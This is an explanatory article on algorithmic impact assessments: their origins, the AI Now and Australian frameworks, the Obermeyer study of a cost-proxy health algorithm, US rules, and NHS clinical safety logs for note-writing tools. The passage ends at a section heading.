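# Algorithmic impact assessments: how the effects of AI systems on people are evaluated

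## What an algorithmic impact assessment is and what it covers

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured, documented inquiry into how an AI system affects people. An organisation carries it out before putting the system into use and repeats it while the system runs. The assessment covers everyone whose treatment or chances the system changes, usually called affected people. They include people who never use the system, such as a job applicant whom a screening tool ranks low. The duty to assess can fall on the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market and knows how it was built, or on the deployer, which uses the system in its own work and knows what its staff will do with the output.

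In practice, people use the name more loosely. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, found that it covered a range of processes and documents, and that no law or institution had settled its meaning. Some of the confusion comes from related practices that address narrower questions.

### An accurate system can still do harm

Developers commonly judge a system by a performance metric, a numerical measure of how well it does its set task. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of the system's answers that are right. The following invented example describes a system with good accuracy but bad effects.

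Suppose a city housing office interviews everyone who applies for a public flat. Many applicants miss the interview, so the office buys a system that predicts who will not come, and it books a second applicant into each of their slots. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 work nights. The predictions are right 95 per cent of the time, both for night workers and for everyone else. But half of the night workers miss a daytime interview, against a tenth of the others, and the system flags them far more often. It makes ten errors about night workers, and eight of these involve people who turn up and find somebody else in their slot. It makes 40 errors about the other applicants, but only ten are of this kind. Everyone who loses a slot this way goes to the back of the waiting list. Among applicants who keep the appointment, 8 per cent of night workers (8 of 100) lose their place, compared with 1.4 per cent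 of the others (10 of 720).

This system would pass a performance test. It might also pass a bias audit, which statistically compares a tool's outcomes across groups. An auditor who compared men with women, or one ethnic group with another, could easily find no gap, because the office never recorded who works nights. Even if an auditor found the gap, measuring it would not establish whether evening interviews would have solved the problem without software, how an applicant gets a lost place back, or who has the authority to switch the system off. An impact assessment addresses those questions, and a bias audit can provide part of the answer. Watkins and colleagues note that auditing is narrower and better developed than impact assessment, and that people often confuse the two.

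A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) has a different starting point, the processing of personal data. European data protection law requires one when that processing is high-risk. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a 2018 proposal from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues argued that organisations do not share DPIAs with the public, and that DPIAs have no built-in review by outside researchers and no procedure for individuals to object. DPIAs can also miss systems that affect people without profiling individuals. Some predictive policing tools, for example, forecast crime by location but can still send more police into some communities than others.

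A public register, which is simpler still, lists the systems a government uses, with a few facts about each. By March 2018 Seattle had begun to publish a list of its surveillance technologies, but its departments had not yet started writing impact reports on the ones already in use. Reisman and colleagues thought even a bare list was valuable, because researchers and residents cannot ask about a system they have never heard of. Residents can learn from such a list that a system exists and what it is for, but not whom it has hurt.

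### From environmental law to the AI Now proposal

The method comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" and to report this in an environmental impact statement. According to Watkins and colleagues, the law's drafters decided against further substantive legislation and a long fight over who ran the agencies. They hoped that having to show the public the environmental effects of their projects would lead agencies to change those projects.

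Environmental impact assessments have a mixed record. Reisman and colleagues credit them with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values, but concede that they have not solved environmental degradation. They also describe a failure that bears directly on algorithms, in which assessors had to predict social effects in a community that was not their own. The assessors of a highway project in Corpus Christi, Texas, missed that the route would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, and residents later reached a multi-million-dollar settlement with the Federal Highway Administration. Critics cited by Watkins and colleagues go further, arguing that the assessments can help projects get approved and make them look respectable.

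The fields of privacy, data protection and human rights each developed their own form of impact assessment, and these forms distribute power differently. In an environmental assessment, developers and advocacy groups take opposite sides in a formal procedure. In a human rights assessment, a company typically hires experts to study its business and then decides itself what to change. Anyone designing an assessment for algorithms therefore has to choose which arrangement to copy.

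Reisman and colleagues copied the environmental one. Their proposal is for public agencies, and it runs in five steps.

1. The agency reviews the system before it commits to using it, while residents and elected officials can still push back. The rule holds however the system arrives. Palantir, a data analysis company, gave its platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council.
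2. The agency publishes four things, in a fixed order: its definition of an "automated decision system"; a description of each system, with its purpose, reach and timetable; a self-assessment of possible errors, bias and harms, with ways to address them; and a plan for giving outside researchers access. The definition does a good deal of work. If it is too broad, staff must assess a spell-checker, and if it is too narrow, the software that assigns children to schools escapes.
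3. The public comments, either on each of these documents in turn or on all of them together.
4. A challenge period follows. If the agency has hidden a system, accepted a vendor's sweeping claim of trade secrecy or assessed its system poorly, and will not put the matter right, people can go to an oversight body or a court. A successful challenge can prevent the agency from using the system.
5. The agency renews the assessment on a schedule, for example every two years, with a light update if little has changed.

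Researchers are given access because some harms cannot be seen in a single case. A full explanation of a single police stop in New York would not have revealed that over 80 per cent of the people stopped under the city's "stop and frisk" policy were Black or Latino. To make such access possible, Reisman and colleagues want agencies to require vendors, in their contracts, to waive trade secrecy over testing, validation and disparate impact.

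They raise two objections to their own scheme. Without oversight, an assessment can become a formality, so they include a challenge period. Outside review may also become unpaid work for researchers and communities, so they suggest a publicly funded oversight body or payment for auditors. They argue less convincingly that an assessment in New Orleans would have brought closer scrutiny of Palantir's system and possibly its rejection. Journalists exposed the arrangement, and the mayor's office let the contract expire, which is good evidence for disclosure but little evidence for the other steps. Watkins and colleagues also warn that interested parties can manipulate a badly designed public comment procedure, and that inviting people to speak does not make an agency answerable to them.

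### The parts of a full assessment

The 2018 proposal is mostly about procedure. A useful current model for what an assessment should cover is *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), which the Digital Transformation Agency, the Australian government's adviser on digital matters, wrote for officials who plan to use AI.

An assessment begins with the purpose. Officials must describe the problem without mentioning AI, then explain how AI would help, then list alternatives without AI that might be cheaper, safer or more reliable. This order is sensible because it can keep officials from assuming at the outset that they need software. A housing office that describes its problem as "many applicants miss their interviews" rather than "we need to predict missed interviews" may think of opening in the evening.

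Next the officials identify the people the system will affect, directly or indirectly, preferably in a workshop with a varied group of colleagues. For each set of affected people, they state the expected benefits in terms that somebody can check after launch. The housing office, for example, might count the interview slots it fills.

Assessing possible harms takes more work. Reisman and colleagues distinguish harms of allocation, in which a group loses access to a resource such as a mortgage, from harms of representation, in which a system reinforces a group's subordination. Their example of representational harm is Google's photo service, which labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Research on bias has concentrated on allocation, so assessors can easily overlook harms of representation. The Australian tool has a category for stereotyping, as well as categories for discrimination,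 access to services, privacy and security. For each category, an official rates the likelihood of harm and its consequences, which range from "insignificant" to "severe", and a matrix combines the two ratings into a level of risk. If colleagues disagree, they use the higher rating, and the system as a whole gets the rating of its worst category. The Digital Transformation Agency also tells officials to gather information on how long each impact would last and whether it could be reversed. Even if the housing office restores an applicant's place in a queue, for example, the applicant may already have spent months in a shelter.

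One weakness of the scale is that its descriptions of the serious levels depend heavily on how many people a harm reaches. Its example of a "minor" consequence is discrimination that affects "a small number of individuals", while "severe" involves a broad part of the population. The eight night workers could lose their chance of a home and the consequence could still count as minor. The agency calls its examples illustrative, so a careful official could rate the case higher, but the wording does not encourage a higher rating.

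Officials then examine how benefits and harms are distributed across groups, which requires them to define fairness. Fairness can mean treating similar individuals similarly or producing similar outcomes for different groups, and these two aims can conflict. The Digital Transformation Agency asks officials to record which definition they chose and why, set thresholds in advance, and plan what they will do if the system doesn't meet them. It also recommends talking to affected communities, because metrics don't capture everything. The housing office, for example, would probably have learned about night work only by talking to applicants.

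The next step is mitigation, which means taking measures to make a harm less likely or less severe. The tool separates inherent risk, the level before any new safeguards, from residual risk, the level once they are in place. Readers of the record can then see how much of the final rating depends on safeguards that may not work.

Oversight and redress concern what happens when the safeguards fail. For oversight, the guidance suggests naming the people who can stop the system, and it includes a question about whether the official who makes a decision can override the output. Redress is what an affected person can do about a decision. If AI materially influenced an action with legal or otherwise significant effects, the agency should tell the affected person about AI's role and explain how to challenge the action. The person should keep every right of review they would have if a human had made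 the decision, and someone at the agency must be able to answer questions about the system in court.

Monitoring after launch keeps the assessment accurate. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, which binds agencies, officials must check and update the assessment whenever the use of the system changes materially. They should also watch for changes that a vendor makes without asking them. High-risk uses need a review at least every 12 months.

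The last step is to decide whether to deploy the system. In the Australian procedure, a system whose risks are all low can go ahead after a short first assessment. If any risk is medium or high, officials must complete the full assessment, cut the project back until the risks are low, or drop it. The procedure departs from the 2018 proposal by Reisman and colleagues. An agency's own officers write and approve the assessment, a board or senior executive governs high-risk uses, and the register that agencies must keep is internal. Officials can use the procedure to stop a project, but it gives residents nothing like the power to block a system that Reisman and colleagues wanted them to have.

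### Impacts are measures, and harms are what people suffer

Watkins and colleagues argue that assessors never record harm itself. They use "harm" to mean what a person lives through, and "impact" to mean something assessors construct to represent that harm in a form an institution can measure and act on. An impact is therefore a proxy, and it can diverge from the harm it represents.

The housing office might define its impact as the share of kept appointments lost to double booking. That share is 8 per cent for night workers, and the office can track and reduce it. But each lost appointment counts the same, whether the applicant has a spare room at a cousin's house or nowhere to sleep. If the office sent warning texts and the share fell to 2 per cent, its record would show a success regardless of what had happened to the person who lost most.

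Assessors make several choices when they measure an effect. They tend to pick effects they can count. Watkins and colleagues observe that a development's effect on a city's tax base is easier to quantify than its effect on a neighbourhood's sense of community. Assessors must also decide what caused an effect, such as whether the night workers lost their appointments because of the software or because of the office's opening hours. An assessor who blames the opening hours may not count the loss as an effect of the software at all. The results also depend on when the assessment takes place. Before launch, assessors can only predict effects, using tests and earlier cases. Afterwards, they can interview and observe people, and might find that some night workers have stopped applying, which a count of lost appointments would not include.

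Watkins and colleagues still see value in assessment. If people construct impacts, they can construct them better, and the people harmed can help decide what gets measured. But two of their warnings apply even to a good measure. Finding an impact does not repair it unless somebody has the power and the duty to act. And when harms and benefits are weighed together, a small gain for many people can appear to justify a severe loss for a few.

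### Where governments require assessments

Australian government agencies, outside defence and the intelligence community, have until 15 December 2026 to start assessing uses of AI that are in scope, and until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing uses, according to the Digital Transformation Agency. A use is in scope if, for example, it could do more than insignificant harm or will materially influence an administrative decision. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, extends to private companies. Article 35 covers the impact assessment of high-impact AI, according to the official English text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025). The duty is soft. Operators must "make efforts" to assess effects on fundamental rights before they build such AI into a product or service, the law firm Cooley reports in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). High-impact areas include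 hiring, lending and health care, the lawyer Lee Geun-woo (2026) writes in a newspaper column. He adds that the government has deferred the penalties but not the duties. Canada has a scored questionnaire for government decisions, the European Union has legislated for a fundamental rights impact assessment, and Colorado has repealed its duty to assess high-risk AI.

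## A US care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

An assessor who counts lost appointments is using a proxy for harm. Developers also use proxies when they train software to predict something easy to measure instead of what its users care about. The best-known example is commercial software that US hospitals used to find patients who needed extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients to whom the software gave the same score.

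### How a score led to extra care

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complex illnesses. Patients get dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and better coordination of their care. The programmes are expensive, so places are limited. Ideally, places would go to the patients who would benefit most. Because that is hard to estimate, hospitals assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and bought software to find them. Health systems used this algorithm for some 100 million people, according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*.

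The algorithm scored every patient at the hospital in the study during the programme's enrolment period. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who reviewed some background information and considered whether the programme would help.

The algorithm calculated the score from the previous year's insurance claims, which included the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The developer deliberately left out race. The algorithm predicted the patient's total medical cost in the coming year, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need.

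Predicting cost was a reasonable choice because sicker people usually cost more to treat, insurers keep good records of spending, and the programmes exist partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, it also measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### Two patients with the same illnesses and different bills

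Two hypothetical patients, Ann and Beth, each have five active chronic conditions. Ann lives near a hospital and sees a specialist whenever her doctor suggests it. Beth works two jobs, has no car and puts off appointments. Ann's care costs $2,000 a year per condition, or $10,000 in total, while Beth's costs $1,250 per condition, or $6,250.

The algorithm predicts that each woman will cost the same next year as this year, and both predictions are correct. The hospital offers a place to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, so Ann gets a nurse and Beth does not. At $1,250 per condition, Beth would need eight conditions to qualify.

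Now suppose that every White patient's care costs as much per condition as Ann's, and every Black patient's as much as Beth's. One common test of fairness is calibration, which asks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever group they belong to. In the notation that Obermeyer and colleagues use, there is no bias if

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

where R is the risk score, Y is the outcome and E is the average. If Y is cost, the algorithm passes, because everyone with a predicted cost of $10,000 goes on to cost $10,000. If Y is the number of chronic conditions, it fails badly, because at that score White patients have five and Black patients have eight. The test has not changed, only the outcome that the tester put into it.

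### What the hospital's records showed

Outside researchers can rarely do this kind of work, because companies keep their algorithms secret. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the inputs, the quantity the algorithm predicted, and the medical records of patients at a large academic hospital. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients from 2013 to 2015. For each year, they compared each patient's score with their actual costs and health.

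Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for care management, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, as well as higher cholesterol. Based on earlier research, the difference in diabetes severity implied a 30 per cent difference in mortality.

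Differences in spending explained this. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. Their care also involved less spending on surgery and specialists and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues cite other research on the likely causes, which include transport, jobs and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes to Black patients. In one trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine from the hospital's data how much each cause contributed there.

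The researchers ran a simulation to estimate the effect on who got help. They compared White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The simulation behind the second figure only replaced White patients with Black ones, and never brought in a very sick White patient from below the cut-off. PBS therefore misread the figure when it presented it as the share that would reflect the true proportion of the sickest patients. The simulation also relied on illness counts for the year ahead, which a hospital would not have when choosing patients. It is good evidence of a large gap at the cut-off, though it poorly predicts whom a better algorithm would select.

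### What happened when the prediction changed

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. All three left out race and differed only in what they predicted. For the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest, the table shows how much of the hospital's total cost and chronic illness they accounted for, and how many of them were Black.

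| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group. It was somewhat less accurate at predicting cost, which matters only if the hospital wants to predict cost.

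Most referred patients reached the programme through doctors, who did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Enrolling the same number of patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2 per cent. An assessor who had listed "a doctor reviews the score" as a mitigation would have been relying on a safeguard that had little effect.

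The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then tried predicting an index that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This was an experimental result, and they were still working on a version for actual use when the study appeared.

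### The question an assessment should have asked

This was outside research on a system already in use, so it was not an impact assessment. But it suggests that every assessment of a predictive system should check whether the predicted quantity is a good proxy for what matters, and whether it is equally good for every group.

An assessor first writes down the programme's purpose, which here was helping people with complex health needs, and what the software predicts, which was cost. The assessor then looks for reasons why cost might not reflect need for some people, finds a separate measure of need, and uses it to compare groups at the same score. The hospital already had the necessary medical records, and the manufacturer had enough data to confirm the problem once someone asked it to check.

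The more usual checks would have missed this problem. The algorithm predicted cost accurately, so it would have passed an accuracy check. A fairness check based on cost would have shown almost no difference between Black and White patients, and a check of the inputs would have shown that race was not among them. A clinical hazard log, which lists the ways software could harm patients, would have helped only if someone had already considered that sick patients could have low healthcare costs.

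A comparison of selection rates, the basis of the impact ratios used in New York's audits of hiring tools, would have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those above the 97th percentile, so the algorithm selected them at about 1.6 times the White rate. An auditor could have concluded that it favoured them. Equalising the two rates would have taken places away from Black patients, who were already sicker than White patients at the cut-off.

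### Need is also hard to measure

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health need. Patients get a diagnosis only after seeing a doctor, so those who rarely see one may have illnesses that nobody has recorded. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the count understates their need and the true gap is wider than the study found. A count also gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as failing kidneys. Laboratory results capture severity better, but only for people who have had the tests. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that health has no single precise measure.

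This is a good reason to use several measures, but some are still better than cost. The case against the algorithm is strong because diagnoses and laboratory results were consistent with each other but not with cost. If the diagnoses and laboratory results had conflicted, an assessor would have had a much harder decision.

A deeper problem is that the patients with the greatest need may not be the ones who would benefit most. The sickest patient may be too ill for an extra nurse to help, while a less sick one may be about to have a crisis that a nurse could prevent. The study showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, but it did not measure how much they would have gained from the programme. A model that predicts chronic illness does not predict that either.

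The evidence on these programmes weakens another possible defence, that cost was the right target because the hospital wanted to save money. The programmes do not cut costs overall, and they raise spending on primary care and help at home. They mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital. A hospital that wants to prevent those crises would do better to predict avoidable costs, which in the experiment raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent.

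### Later research on health algorithms

A later paper, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), uses the same case to examine how the choice of inputs affects which patients a model identifies when the quantity it predicts is biased. More data does not necessarily help. For instance, including travel time to a specialist could improve a prediction of cost but lower the scores of people who live far away, however ill they are.

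*Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* describes a different problem, in a formula for estimating kidney function that included race. The formula gave higher estimates for Black patients than for White patients, which delayed Black patients' referral for transplants. Removing race is a natural remedy for that formula, but the developer of the care-management algorithm had excluded race from the start.

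Evidence on how such tools affect patients is still limited. A federal evidence review, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, screened 11,500 citations and included 58 studies. Only 17 of them examined how algorithms affect disparities, while 44 examined ways to reduce bias or disparities (three did both).

### US rules in 2026

The most direct federal rule comes under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes. A regulation published in the Federal Register in 2024 added a provision on "patient care decision support tools". The ban on discriminating through these tools took effect on 1 May 2025 and applies to programmes that receive federal health funding, according to *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a guide by the law firm McDermott. The definition is broad enough to include tools that are not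 automated.

Hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The care-management algorithm used age and sex, so the duty would have covered it. But a reviewer who then looked for race among the inputs would not have found it, and might have looked no further.

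These provisions remain in force. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that a court had struck down only the parts of the 2024 regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The department said it would continue to enforce the protections for race, age and disability. In 2025 the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* described the department's intentions for enforcement on algorithms as unclear, after HHS had reorganised and removed several compliance resources on its website.

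HHS has meanwhile weakened a related protection, its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Until July 2026 the regulations also covered disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. HHS ended that liability and now treats statistical disparities only as possible evidence of intent. This makes Title VI hard to apply to a case like this one, in which the developer excluded race and chose a target that was standard in its industry.

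The department argues that liability for effects encouraged hospitals and other recipients to balance their numbers by race. That is a real risk if regulators look only at selection rates. In this case, however, the researchers repaired the model by changing what it predicted, without using race as an input or setting a quota.

LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change applies only to Title VI. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* argues that later civil rights laws, including Section 1557, followed Title VI in addressing discriminatory effects. Section 1557 may therefore still apply to an algorithm that causes unintended harm, but it would be unwise to count on the present department to use it that way.

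Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information about predictive tools. Since January 2025, certified health-record software has had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, including its intended use, known risks, training data and validation, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. HTI-5, a rule published by ONC, the HHS office responsible for certification, as *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes the requirement. ONC says the wider package will reduce burdens on developers and support innovation. Most of the rule takes effect in late December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027.

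The disclosures alone would not have exposed the cost proxy, because someone still had to ask whether cost meant the same thing for every patient. But that question is easier to ask when the developer has to explain how it validated the tool. *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, has promised to keep providing such documentation voluntarily. Smaller developers will not have to provide it, so hospitals that buy from them will have to get the information through their contracts or test the tools on their own patients.

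## How the NHS in England assesses clinical safety and effects on patients

The National Health Service (NHS) in England expects hospitals to assess the safety of clinical software themselves, using a method that dates from 2009. Assessors start from the manufacturer's safety documents and look for ways the software could injure a patient and for measures that would prevent such injuries. In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, designed a second method for the NHS, in which patients and members of the public discuss how a proposed AI system might affect people like them. There is no public sign that anyone has completed an assessment using this second method.

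### One standard for manufacturers and one for hospitals

Two standards govern clinical safety. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, GP practices and care organisations that deploy them. The current versions date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Manufacturers and deploying organisations each do their own risk assessment. For example, a manufacturer of speech-recognition software can measure how often it transcribes a drug's name incorrectly, but only the hospital can find out whether its doctors read the text before they sign it.

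NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires a supplier to submit three documents. The clinical risk management plan describes how the supplier will manage risk. The hazard log gives a risk rating and controls for each way the system could harm patients. In the clinical safety case report, the supplier draws on both to argue that the system is safe enough to use. NHS England wants the log to show each hazard's history from detection to monitoring, with dates or version numbers so that a reviewer can follow the changes. The hospital then writes its own log and safety case for the setting in which its staff will use the system.

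Both sides appoint a clinical safety officer. In a hospital, this officer often chairs or joins a multidisciplinary team, according to *What is DCB0160*, a guide by the consultancy 8fold Governance. Because each organisation appoints its own officer, the arrangement brings in expertise but little independence.

Health bodies must "have regard to" the existing standards, which is a weaker duty than having to comply with them. NHS England explains this in the papers for its current review, although its web page *Clinical risk management standards* describes compliance as mandatory. Parliament has strengthened the underlying law. The wording changed to "must comply" in July 2025, and since February 2026 the duty can extend to IT suppliers. NHS England is likely to use these powers when it revises the standards, but the 2018 versions keep their existing status.

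### A missing drug allergy in the hazard log

Note-writing tools, which the NHS calls ambient scribes, record a consultation, transcribe it and use a language model to draft a summary or letter. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists missing information, incorrect information and delayed output among the clinical hazards. For instance, a tool might record a condition as a confirmed diagnosis when the patient mentioned it only hypothetically.

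The following example, with invented figures, traces one omission through the log. An NHS trust, which runs a group of hospitals, uses a note-writing tool in 100,000 outpatient appointments a year. At an appointment about her knee, a patient mentions that penicillin once made her throat swell. The tool drafts a good summary of the knee problem but leaves out the penicillin reaction, and the doctor signs it. Six months later, another doctor finds no allergy in her record and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

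This trust scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A likelihood of 1 means less than once in ten years, 4 means about once a year, and 5 means several times a year. The trust's entry might look like this.

| Part of the entry | What the trust records |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The signed note leaves out a drug allergy that the patient mentioned |
| Causes | The patient spoke away from the microphone; the model treated the remark as irrelevant to the knee; the template has no heading for allergies |
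| Effect | A later prescriber gives the drug, and the patient has a severe or fatal reaction |
| Rating before new controls | Severity 5 × likelihood 4 = 20 |
| New controls | An allergy field that the doctor must complete before signing; a warning when the transcript mentions an allergy missing from the record; staff training on microphones and on checking drafts |
| Rating after new controls | Severity 5 × likelihood 1 = 5 |
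| Evidence needed to close the entry | Test results for omissions; a trial of whether doctors notice them; a first audit of real notes |

The log lists causes separately because a control may work for one cause but not another. A warning based on the transcript can't help if the microphone didn't pick up the remark. The compulsory field still helps, because the doctor was in the room and heard it. Severity stays at 5 because the controls make the mistake less likely but don't reduce the harm it could do.

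The likelihood rating depends on how often an omission would lead to a dangerous prescription. Suppose that in 2,000 of the appointments each year, a patient mentions an allergy that is missing from the record. The tool omits the allergy from 5 per cent of these drafts, or 100. Doctors notice 80 of the omissions and sign the other 20 notes. If one in 20 of those patients is later prescribed the drug they are allergic to, the trust can expect one dangerous prescription a year. Suppose that with the new controls, the tool omits the allergy from only 1 per cent of the drafts, or 20, and doctors notice 19 of the omissions. The trust can then expect one dangerous prescription every 20 years.

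Two hospitals could buy the same product, agree on every fact about it and still record different "before" ratings, because assessors disagree about what belongs in the "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" columns of NHS England's template. The training firm Safehand runs more than 25 courses a year, and this confusion comes up on every one, according to its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6*. In the example, the trust treated the doctor's ordinary check as an existing control and took its effect into account. An assessor who rated the tool on its own would expect five dangerous prescriptions a year and would record a "before" rating of 25.

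### What it takes to close the entry

Much of the improvement in the example comes from doctors catching mistakes, and NHS England's rules also depend on this. According to Digital Health News' *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026), staff must check and correct a tool's output before adding it to the patient's record, with extra validation for harder cases such as translation. But requiring doctors to check doesn't show that they notice what is missing. The American doctors who reviewed care-management scores did little to correct them, and NHS England lists overreliance on the tools as a risk. An omission is also harder to notice than a mistake, because there is no wrong word on the page. The trust could test whether doctors catch omissions by deleting allergies from a set of draft notes in a simulation and counting how many the doctors put back.

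The tool's own omission rate needs a separate test. The trust could have actors record appointments in which a patient mentions an allergy, then check whether each draft includes it. Twenty drafts without a miss would be weak evidence, because a tool that misses one allergy in 100 would produce that result about four times in five. It would produce 300 drafts without a miss only about one time in 20, so that result would be reasonable evidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent.

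Real appointments are messier than scripted ones, so the trust also has to audit notes after launch, which requires a record of the appointment to compare them with. NHS England suggests asking suppliers how long they keep the audio, transcripts and final outputs. Deleting recordings quickly protects patients' privacy, but it may destroy the only evidence that a note left something out. The people who write the data protection impact assessment and the people who write the hazard log therefore need to agree on how long to keep recordings.

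If the results are good enough, the safety officer accepts the remaining risk and closes the entry, and the safety case report can cite the tests. The closure applies only to the version the trust tested. In a 2024 letter quoted in Digital Health News' *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review*, Gillian Merron, then minister for patient safety, wrote that the standards cover the whole life of a system, including version upgrades. 8fold Governance likewise says a hospital keeps updating the DCB0160 documents until it retires the system. If the supplier switches to a new language model that writes shorter summaries, the 300 tests no longer show much about allergies, and the trust should reopen the entry and repeat the tests.

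### Rules for note-writing tools in 2025 and 2026

NHS England has changed its position on whether ambient voice technology products are medical devices. In June 2025 it told the health service that any product that summarises consultations needed at least the lowest class of medical device status, according to SSLMCs, a body that represents GPs. On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, published new guidance. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter to hospitals, explains that some products that only transcribe and summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices under current law. Products that support diagnosis or treatment, or act automatically, are still medical devices.

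The tool in the allergy example could well fall outside device regulation now, which makes the hazard log more important. A device manufacturer must by law monitor its product after sale and report serious incidents to the regulator. The maker of an unregulated note-writing tool has no such duty under the device rules, but NHS England applies its safety requirements to every digital product. The July letter also advises hospitals to write monitoring rights into their contracts, including rights that apply when a supplier updates its AI model.

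Hospitals get limited help with the assessment. NHS England keeps a registry of suppliers of ambient scribing tools, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and endorses none of them. A hospital may run a pilot for up to four months, but the supplier must still meet the safety requirements. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* lists example hazard logs among the materials it plans to publish during 2026 and 2027. The guidance sets no maximum error rate, so each trust has to decide what rate of omissions, such as missing allergies, is acceptable. It is hard to see why that rate should differ much between trusts.

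### Weak compliance and little evidence of results

NHS England credits the standards with helping to identify and reduce clinical risks, and with creating a profession of thousands of trained safety officers. It gives no estimate of how much harm the standards have prevented. This would be difficult to estimate, since a hospital that keeps a good log may find more incidents simply because it looks for them.

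There is more evidence about compliance, which is poor. Chueng's *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care* presents a finding that in a typical NHS trust, three out of four digital tools that influence patient care do not demonstrate that they meet minimum legal or clinical safety requirements. Some of those tools may be safe and only lack the paperwork, but without it a hospital has no good way to tell which ones are safe.

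Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care organisations, safety officers and other experts. All of them wanted the requirements to stay mandatory, and they consistently said the current means of enforcement were insufficient. They also identified gaps in how the requirements cover AI, interactions between systems and monitoring after launch. On paperwork, they asked for less duplication and for requirements that increase with risk. They found no existing standard that could replace these two standards.

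One difficulty is that many companies now release small software changes continuously, rather than designing, building and delivering a product in a single sequence. Rewriting the safety case after each change would take a hospital too much time, but if it ignored the changes, the safety case would soon describe a version of the product it no longer used. NHS England consulted on revising the standards from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

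### An assessment that includes patients

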